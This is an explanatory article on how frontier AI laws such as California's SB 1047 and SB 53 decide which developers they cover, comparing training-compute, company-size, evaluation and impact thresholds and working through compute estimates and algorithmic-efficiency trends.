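# How to decide which AI developers a frontier AI law covers: training compute, company size, evaluated risk and impact in California's 2025 expert report and SB 53

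## What does a threshold do in an AI law, and why did California have to choose one?

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as disclosing how they manage risk, letting outsiders assess their models, or reporting accidents. It does not apply to most software or most AI companies, so it has to state which models and developers it covers. California enacted such a law in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 sets two thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations spent on training a model and, for the heaviest duties, $500 million in yearly revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, mainly objecting to its coverage, and the experts he then appointed warned against relying on training operations alone.

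These laws deal with foundation models, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes as general models of language, images, speech or other data that can support a large variety of tasks. Developers build them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. The same model can then power a chatbot, a programming tool and a search engine for lawyers. Because a foundation model has no single purpose, a law can't define it by purpose, as a law on medical devices can, and has to use some other property.

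*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. Its examples, from March 2025, include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. That list is already out of date because "most capable" is a ranking, which changes as new models are released. A company's lawyers need a test they can apply to a specific model.

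The usual reason for singling out the top developers is proportionality. Obligations should match the risk, and they should not be so heavy that a small firm cannot meet them or gives up on building anything. The United States and 29 other governments committed to considering this approach when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. If a law covers too many models, companies and regulators spend time on ones that pose no threat, but covering too few can leave a dangerous model unmonitored.

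### The two parts of a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and places whoever exceeds that value under more regulatory scrutiny than whoever does not. In their example, the quantity is the number of operations used to train a model, and the value is 10^26. A legislature therefore has to decide what to measure, where to set the value, and what should follow from exceeding it. People who argue about AI thresholds are often addressing different decisions among these three.

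Laws have long used thresholds to decide whom they cover. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the threshold for enterprise coverage and are exempt from certain recordkeeping duties. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, banks with $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely. The wage law's threshold is low enough to exempt only the smallest businesses, while the banking law's is high enough to single out a few very large banks. A frontier AI law works like the banking law, though its sponsors usually also defend it on the wage law's grounds, arguing that start-ups should be spared the burden.

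Both examples are rough, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that all thresholds are. Most risks vary continuously, so a bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. A threshold also has to use something measurable, even where the underlying risk is not. Assets are a tolerable measure for banks because a large balance sheet is a good part of what makes a failure dangerous. The risks of AI models are harder to measure, and nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. By January 2025, the lawmakers who had set AI-specific thresholds had mostly settled on using the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy.

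### How to count training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer must perform to train a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually as the model processes its data. Nearly all of the operations are multiplications and additions of floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is therefore measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

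The abbreviation is easily confused with FLOP/s or FLOPS, which stands for operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The same chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, so only a company that runs a great many chips at once can reach that total.

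Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model, the other from the hardware. For language models the design method has a well-known shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. The shortcut leaves out some work that depends on how much text the model processes at once, but this was a small share of the total for the models in that paper.

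Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked case because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The Llama Team reports the same figure for pre-training. One of the largest openly released models of 2024 therefore took a little under two-fifths of 10^26 operations to train, well past the European Union's line of 10^25. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size.

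The shortcut formula should count only the parameters used for each token. A "dense" model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, but the common "mixture-of-experts" design uses only some of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives a figure of 1.3 × 10^24 operations for training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. That model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Using all 400 billion in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much. The parameter count a company announces can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model is above a compute threshold.

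The hardware method ignores the design of the model and asks what the machines did:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to this kind of accounting, gives the rated speed of an H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would therefore take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. With 10,000 chips, the same job would take more than nine months.

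The main weakness of this method is utilisation, the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach. A later version of the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At full rated speed, those hours would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the design method gives 3.8 × 10^25. The two agree only if the chips averaged about 35% of their rated speed, which is an ordinary figure. An official who knew the chip-hours and assumed full speed would have wrongly placed the model above a 10^26 threshold.

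Differences in how operations are counted can cause smaller errors. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring software counts a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, while chip makers' specifications usually count it as two, so a careless comparison can be off by a factor of two. Chips can also run calculations with fewer digits of precision, which is faster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every operation the same, whatever its precision. The Forum is an industry body of major AI developers, and this recommendation does not lower its members' compute totals.

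Deciding which work to count in the total is harder. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the question as unresolved because there is no standard method. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They estimated that fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model on further data, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of in 2024. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone fine-tunes a model. SB 53, by contrast, includes later fine-tuning.

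The exact method of counting training compute matters mainly for models close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the method was not critical, because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference in the count equals about six months of growth, which near the threshold may decide whether the law covers a company's current model or only its next one. The EU accepts some imprecision. Its July 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate compute from the hardware or the model's architecture, but require a record of how it did so, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

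### Where 10^26 came from

The figure entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report to the government on their "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The reports were to cover what training the companies were doing or planning, who held the finished parameters and how well they guarded them, and how the models performed when testers deliberately tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.

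The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depended mostly on ability. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. A company cannot easily tell in advance whether its next model will fit that description, so the order required the Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and it supplied thresholds to use in the meantime. The threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as genomes. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, the size of the 100,000-chip cluster in the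 example above.

So 10^26 began as a temporary substitute for a judgement about dangerous abilities, until someone could write a better test. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then, California legislators had already taken up the same threshold.

### SB 1047 and its double test

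State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Before training a model, covered developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harms of similar gravity. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that the state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm from models under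 their direct control.

With duties like these, it mattered which developers had to meet them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and used computing power costing more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable assessment of that cost, using average market prices for rented cloud computing when training began. Bommasani and colleagues describe the bill as using the monetary cost of training, with a threshold of $100 million, which is half of the test.

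The earlier example gives a rough idea of which condition would have been stricter. A hundred thousand chips running for 29 days make about 69 million chip-hours, so $100 million works out to $1.44 per chip-hour. If chips of that kind rent for more than $1.44 an hour, any model that passes 10^26 has already cost more than $100 million, and the cost test adds nothing. If they rent for less, or if faster chips do more work per dollar, a model can pass 10^26 but cost too little to be covered. Computing has long been getting cheaper, so the dollar threshold would probably have mattered more over time.

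From 2027, the bill would have let the Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold by regulation, but the $100 million threshold was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the bill would not have covered any model that cost less than $100 million to train. The working group's shorthand is incomplete, but it includes the part of the test that officials could not have changed.

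Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations is about four-fifths of the compute Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Hardly anyone who adapts a model for a business does work on that scale, so ordinary adapters would have stayed free of the developer's duties. The original developer's safety protocol would still have had to address what others might make from its model.

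### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, put the choice of threshold at the centre of the dispute. The key question, as he framed it, was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on an evaluation of the system's actual risks, whatever its size. (He described the bill's test correctly, as cost and computations together.)

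He complained both that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". It also applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Lowering the compute threshold would have covered more of the small models but also more of the harmless uses, and raising it would have covered fewer of both. No threshold could have answered both complaints, because he objected to using compute as the measure.

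Newsom's worry about small models was reasonable, but he gave no example, writing that such models "may emerge". The federal order had already partly addressed this worry by setting a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. SB 1047 adopted the order's general threshold of 10^26 and its description of a large computing cluster, but not the biological threshold.

The complaint about basic functions is weaker as a criticism of this bill. SB 1047 was aimed at catastrophes, and its premise was that a very capable model is dangerous because of what anyone who gets hold of it, including a thief, could make it do. On that view, it makes little difference that most customers use the model to draft emails. Someone who thinks the danger lies mainly in how institutions use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, will find the premise irrelevant. Newsom's message leans towards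 the second view but does not entirely reject the first. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted. But he would not accept a solution without what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom commissioned one the same day. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three people to help the state work out its guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, then dean of computing, data science and society at the University of California, Berkeley.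 They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. That December, the group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) promised a public draft early in 2025 and a final report by the summer. It also stated that the work was the co-leads' own and did not represent their institutions.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew more than 60 responses, and the final report followed on 17 June. Most of it concerns what companies should disclose, how to protect whistleblowers, and how to collect reports of harm. The writers took no position for or against any bill. But none of their proposals could become law until someone decided which companies would have to comply, and the report's last main section addresses that decision.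 Some respondents argued that compute thresholds were useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly than the draft had. Everyone who raised the subject acknowledged that such thresholds have significant flaws.

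## Which kinds of threshold did the working group compare, and by what tests?

The working group treated training compute as only one of many things a law could measure. Bommasani and colleagues start from how foundation models and their developers differ. Developers vary in corporate form, headcount and location, and they use very different amounts of money, data, computing and energy. The finished models vary in design, in whether they handle images and sound as well as text, and even more in what they can do. Some developers let anyone download a model, some sell access to it, and some keep it to themselves. Customers then put the models to widely different uses. A legislature could base a threshold on almost any of these differences, which the group sorts into four families: properties of the developer, of the resources used to build the model, of the model itself, and of its impact.

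### Four places to draw the line

A developer-level threshold measures the company, for example by its number of employees, usually to spare small firms that lack the staff to comply. The working group compares it to a rule from the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), that partially exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of work-related injuries and illnesses. The exemption exists mainly because small firms have fewer people to fill in the logs, since a fall from a roof is just as bad in a small firm as in a large one.

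A cost-level threshold measures the resources used to build a model, such as training compute, money, energy and the size of the dataset. It could confine the law to models that need a great deal of capital, so that the rules do not become a barrier to new competitors. The working group compares this kind of threshold to a permit programme under the Clean Air Act. Facilities in certain categories, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they emit, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. For all other facilities, the threshold is 250 tons.

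This analogy is loose, because tons of pollutant are more or less the harm itself, while training operations are only an input. A permit rule based on how much coal a plant burns would be closer. Still, a compute threshold can share two features of the air programme. The programme applies to what a plant *could* emit, so the regulator can act before the plant pollutes, and it sets different values for different kinds of plant, much as President Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

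A model-level threshold depends on how the model performs in tests. A law could cover models that do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for finding software weaknesses, since those models might help someone carry out a cyberattack. Product safety law already works like this for lead. Laboratories test children's products, and no accessible part of a product for children 12 or under may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. A lead test gives much the same result whoever runs it, but a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers work to draw the ability out, so Heim and Koessler would have them fine-tune and otherwise enhance the model first.

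An impact-level threshold measures how widely people use a model or what they use it for. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. A similar count of a model's commercial users could identify the models that much of the economy depends on. Bommasani and colleagues add that the kind of use also matters, since a model that helps decide who gets a job, a house or parole can do serious harm with few users. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes an earlier Stanford proposal that would have set its upper tier by demonstrated market impact, whereas the EU's AI Act uses compute by default.

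### Matching the threshold to the purpose

The working group's default rule is to choose the kind of threshold that fits the regulation's purpose. In its examples, legislators who want to encourage start-ups can exempt small businesses by headcount or revenue. If they want to discourage people from misusing a dangerous capability, they can sort developers by how their models score in tests of that capability. If they are worried about large-scale disruption or harm from widespread adoption, they can use a measure of impact.

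Training compute does not appear in any of these examples. Policymakers have used it as a proxy for some mixture of greater capability, misuse risk and downstream harm, so a compute threshold works only as well as compute tracks them. This is part of the reason the working group later advises against using compute alone.

The rule is sensible, but people who accept it will still disagree about the threshold if they disagree about what a frontier AI law is for. SB 1047 had at least two purposes: to prevent catastrophes, which favors testing models, and to leave smaller developers alone, which favors measuring companies or their spending. Newsom's veto message added a third concern, whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, which favors measuring impact.

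Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote *Scoping and Definitions Comments* at the Institute for Law & AI and sent it to the working group that April. They argue that the distinctive problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, and not from their creators, "who vary considerably", or their users. That favours a threshold based on the model, or on something closely tied to it. They also doubt that a law should rely on one number. It can exempt small businesses outright, give smaller companies only the reporting duties, or define "covered model" differently for different obligations. They observe that disputes about a threshold are often about its burden on one class of company, and that moving the threshold for everyone is a clumsy way to help that class.

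The choice of threshold also depends on how burdensome the duties are. Heim and Koessler would attach light, provisional duties to crude measures of risk and reserve burdensome, definitive ones for better measures. On their view, a legislature can use a rough threshold to decide who must notify the government, but not to decide whether a company may release its model.

### Determination time, measurability and external verifiability

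A threshold can suit its purpose and still be unworkable, so Bommasani and colleagues add three practical tests.

Determination time is when a developer can first know whether it is over the threshold. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, and often does so for its own budget. It learns how the model scores on evaluations only once the model exists, and how many people use it only after release. Developers that know early have time to prepare. A legislature can hardly expect a company to have followed rules about its training data if the company first learns after release that the law covers it. Heim and Koessler give the example of a developer that expects to cross a compute threshold and can therefore protect the model from theft during training.

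Evidence of a model's impact comes too late to determine which developers should take precautions during training, but it could be used to decide whether to lift a duty later. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law could release a model from some requirements if, after months of use, it has not materially contributed to a particular risk.

Measurability covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. The writers warn that without such agreement, a law may stall while companies and officials argue over details. Some questions about measuring training compute are unsettled, such as which work to include, but Arnold and Bernardo point out that developers' totals usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most companies will know which side of a threshold they are on. They propose clarity as a separate criterion, meaning how surely a company can predict that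 the law will apply to it and how quickly a regulator can settle doubtful cases. An article from the law firm Cravath (2026) questions the use of computing operations as a measure but still favours a bright line of some kind, on the grounds that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

External verifiability is whether anyone other than the developer can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues, the working group's writers, think outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation. They think checking training compute may require a way to monitor the developer's machines, and that the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, consider compute easier to verify, because a company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data,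 while testing capabilities may require access to sensitive details.

They assume different people will do the checking. A university researcher can rerun a published test on a publicly available model but can't see how much computing a data centre did to train it. A cloud provider can see how long its chips ran, but when a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider has that record. Outside testers also need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. For duties that begin during training, compute is probably easier to check wherever developers rent their chips. Evaluations become easier to check once the public can use the model.

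### What happened when New York employers decided for themselves

The working group's evidence that verification matters comes from a hiring law, New York City's Local Law 144. The law, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex, and they must post the results online. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

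The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give its score. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and the law has no formal way to challenge that decision.

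Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what an outsider could find out. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the searches had missed anything.

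The researchers found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). The rates were similarly low among the 267 employers with New York jobs open at the time, which had posted 14 reports and 12 notices. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no report online may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere the students did not find. The students also could not have seen notices sent only to applicants, because they did not submit applications. A missing report does not prove a violation, because outsiders do not know which employers had to publish one. The researchers call this situation "null compliance"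 and could therefore count only the employers that complied, not those that broke the law.

Employers may also have withheld audits with bad results. An audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, and by convention a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet in a companion study people who work in the audit industry estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues' data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the tools in the published audits may have been fair.

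Later evidence also suggests that the law has worked poorly. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every public audit from the law's start to early November 2024 and found 116. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the responsible department. The law therefore had enforcement problems that a better definition would not have fixed, in addition to the weakness of letting employers decide for themselves whether it applied.

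A frontier AI law with a compute threshold should be less vulnerable than New York's hiring law, because coverage depends on a count of operations rather than on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Far fewer companies train models on this scale than hire staff in New York, so a regulator could ask each of them. But the developer still counts the operations itself, and if it reports nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is below the threshold or has miscounted. A law that covered any model its developer judged to be dangerous would come much closer to repeating New York's mistake.

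### Why no family passes every test

Bommasani and colleagues do not grade company size on the three practical tests, so the first row below is based on how businesses ordinarily count staff and revenue. The last column, risk-tracking, shows how closely each measure follows the risk that the law is meant to manage. Arnold and Bernardo asked the working group to add this criterion.

| Family | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability | Risk-tracking |
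|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (staff, revenue) | Before training | Easy, though AI work may be a small part of a large company | Good where the company publishes audited accounts, weaker elsewhere | Weak |
| Cost (training compute) | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Fairly good methods, with disputes about what to include | Possible for whoever runs the chips | Moderate, and may weaken |
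| Model (evaluation results) | After the model exists | Hard, with little agreement on which tests to trust | Possible for outsiders with access to the model | Strong if the tests are sound |
| Impact (users, kinds of use) | After release | Users are countable on the developer's own service, but hard to count for a downloadable model | Depends on market monitoring | Strong for harm from wide use, weaker for misuse by a few people |

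Company size does best on the three practical tests, so a legislature that considered nothing else would choose revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is why the working group advises against generic measures of company size. The group's rule about purpose is meant to prevent the mistake of choosing a threshold on practical grounds alone, but Arnold and Bernardo's separate column makes that mistake easier to see.

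The other rows reflect a trade-off that better drafting cannot remove. Harm comes after a company has trained and tested a model and people have begun using it, so measures closer to the harm become available later. Evaluation results and impact are promising indicators of risk, but they are harder to measure and come too late for duties that apply during training. Compute is available earlier than either and is closer to the harm than company size, which helps explain both why lawmakers keep choosing it and why so few people are happy with it.

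Arnold and Bernardo also wanted the working group to consider resilience to circumvention, meaning how hard it is for a company to evade the threshold. Heim and Koessler had made the same point in 2024. A developer that trains with less compute, using the same methods, generally gets a weaker model, so avoiding a compute threshold that way also reduces the risk. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower its score on a benchmark while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. A known gap in compute thresholds is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model can perform similarly with much less training compute of its own. The final report mentions distillation as an accounting problem, but it did not add resilience to circumvention to its three highlighted tests.

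### Replacing the number and replacing the measure

Because each kind of threshold has weaknesses, the working group rejects using a single metric for every law. It supports this position by quoting a 2024 comment to a federal agency by Alondra Nelson and colleagues. Bommasani was one of the signatories, so the agreement is not surprising. The working group's model for combining measures is the EU's AI Act, which sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations but also lets the regulator consider benchmark results, energy use, the number of registered business users and other factors. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

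Whatever combination a legislature picks, Bommasani and colleagues want it to be able to change both the values and the metrics. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, an official can lower the value. If training compute stops tracking capability at all, changing the value won't help, and the law needs a different metric. Arnold and Bernardo, who call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, expect a fixed definition to go wrong by default. It may keep covering models that have turned out to be harmless, miss dangerous ones that need less compute, or do both.

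The working group cites SB 1047 as a warning, writing that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. The group overlooks a state agency's power to change the number of operations in the compute threshold, though the agency could not have replaced operations with another measure.

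## Why did the working group say training compute should not be used alone?

The case for combining measures depends largely on the faults of training compute. Bommasani and colleagues give five reasons not to rely on it, but they also grant it three strengths. Fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and companies that operate or monitor data centres may be able to check the total. These strengths are all practical, and the floor area of a data centre would have them too. Compute differs from floor area because there is evidence that it predicts how capable a model will be.

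### Why compute predicts capability

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Heim and Koessler use this pattern to link compute to risk. They argue that lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and that better performance goes with greater risk. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders. People also rely more heavily on a model that works well, so its failures do more damage.

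Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give an idea of how much capability extra compute buys. These researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on that benchmark. GPT-4, in its March 2023 version, stands at 1.60 on the scale, and GPT-5 at its "high" setting stands at 2.65. The researchers then related capability to compute with a simple equation:

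capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods. To isolate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, because these share algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With methods held fixed, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance with compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

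For years, the most capable language models were consistently the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from the time of GPT-4, relied on this pattern. If it continued, new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and a regulator watching those models would see the dangers early.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million, leaving out staff and earlier experiments and using what they call rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental. A compute threshold can therefore exempt university groups and most start-ups without mentioning company size. A fixed threshold would gradually exempt fewer of them as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the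 computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a 10^26 run to a tenth in about seven years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers have so far increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen, and the cost of training leading models has risen dramatically.

### Different kinds of model need different amounts of compute

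The first weakness the working group lists is that models of different modalities (kinds of data, such as text, images or sound) currently take vastly different amounts of compute to train. Training compute depends roughly on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a field with smaller models or less data will have lower totals, even if its models are very good at what they do.

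President Biden's executive order allowed for the risk from specialised models trained with little compute by setting its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) broadly favours governing AI through hardware, but lists specialised, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities as one limit of that approach. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave part of the problem to other regulation.

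Legislators could set a separate compute threshold for each modality, but they would need to know in advance which fields are dangerous. Separate thresholds also work badly for models that mix modalities, such as Google's Gemini 2.0, which takes in text, code, images, audio and video. If a developer adds a large collection of genomes to a language model's training data, someone has to decide which threshold applies. The executive order's biological threshold covered models trained "primarily" on such data, so a general model trained on some biological data would still have been subject to the higher threshold.

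This objection is weaker against a frontier AI law than against compute thresholds in general. Such a law covers foundation models, which are by definition general in their output, so a narrow model for designing proteins may fall outside it regardless of training compute. Because lowering the compute threshold would not bring that model in, a legislature worried about such models would have to change the kind of model the law covers or write a separate law.

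### Algorithms keep getting more efficient

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. Developers design better networks, find a better balance between model size and the quantity of data, or clean up the data. These changes raise b in the equation above, so a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. For this reason, the working group warned that compute thresholds might need very frequent updates.

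Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this change six months after the working group's final report. They took the models that led on capability when they came out, left out those built by distillation, and calculated how fast b had risen. The answer was 0.297 points a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

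So a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a sixth of that in a year. The time for a tenfold fall follows from the same figure:

12 × ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 15 months

On this estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today by using 10^25, the European Union's threshold, in about 15 months. The older estimate is slower. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Ho and a different group of co-authors found in 2024 that the compute needed had halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.83-fold fall each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to threefold. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 25 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

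| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 does the work of today's 10^26 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Threefold (2024 estimate, rounded) | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ninefold (Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only) | 13 months | 1.2 × 10^24 |

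The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because they had only three model families from which to estimate k. The first generation of Llama implies about a fivefold improvement a year, the second about fourfold, and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, although Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted.

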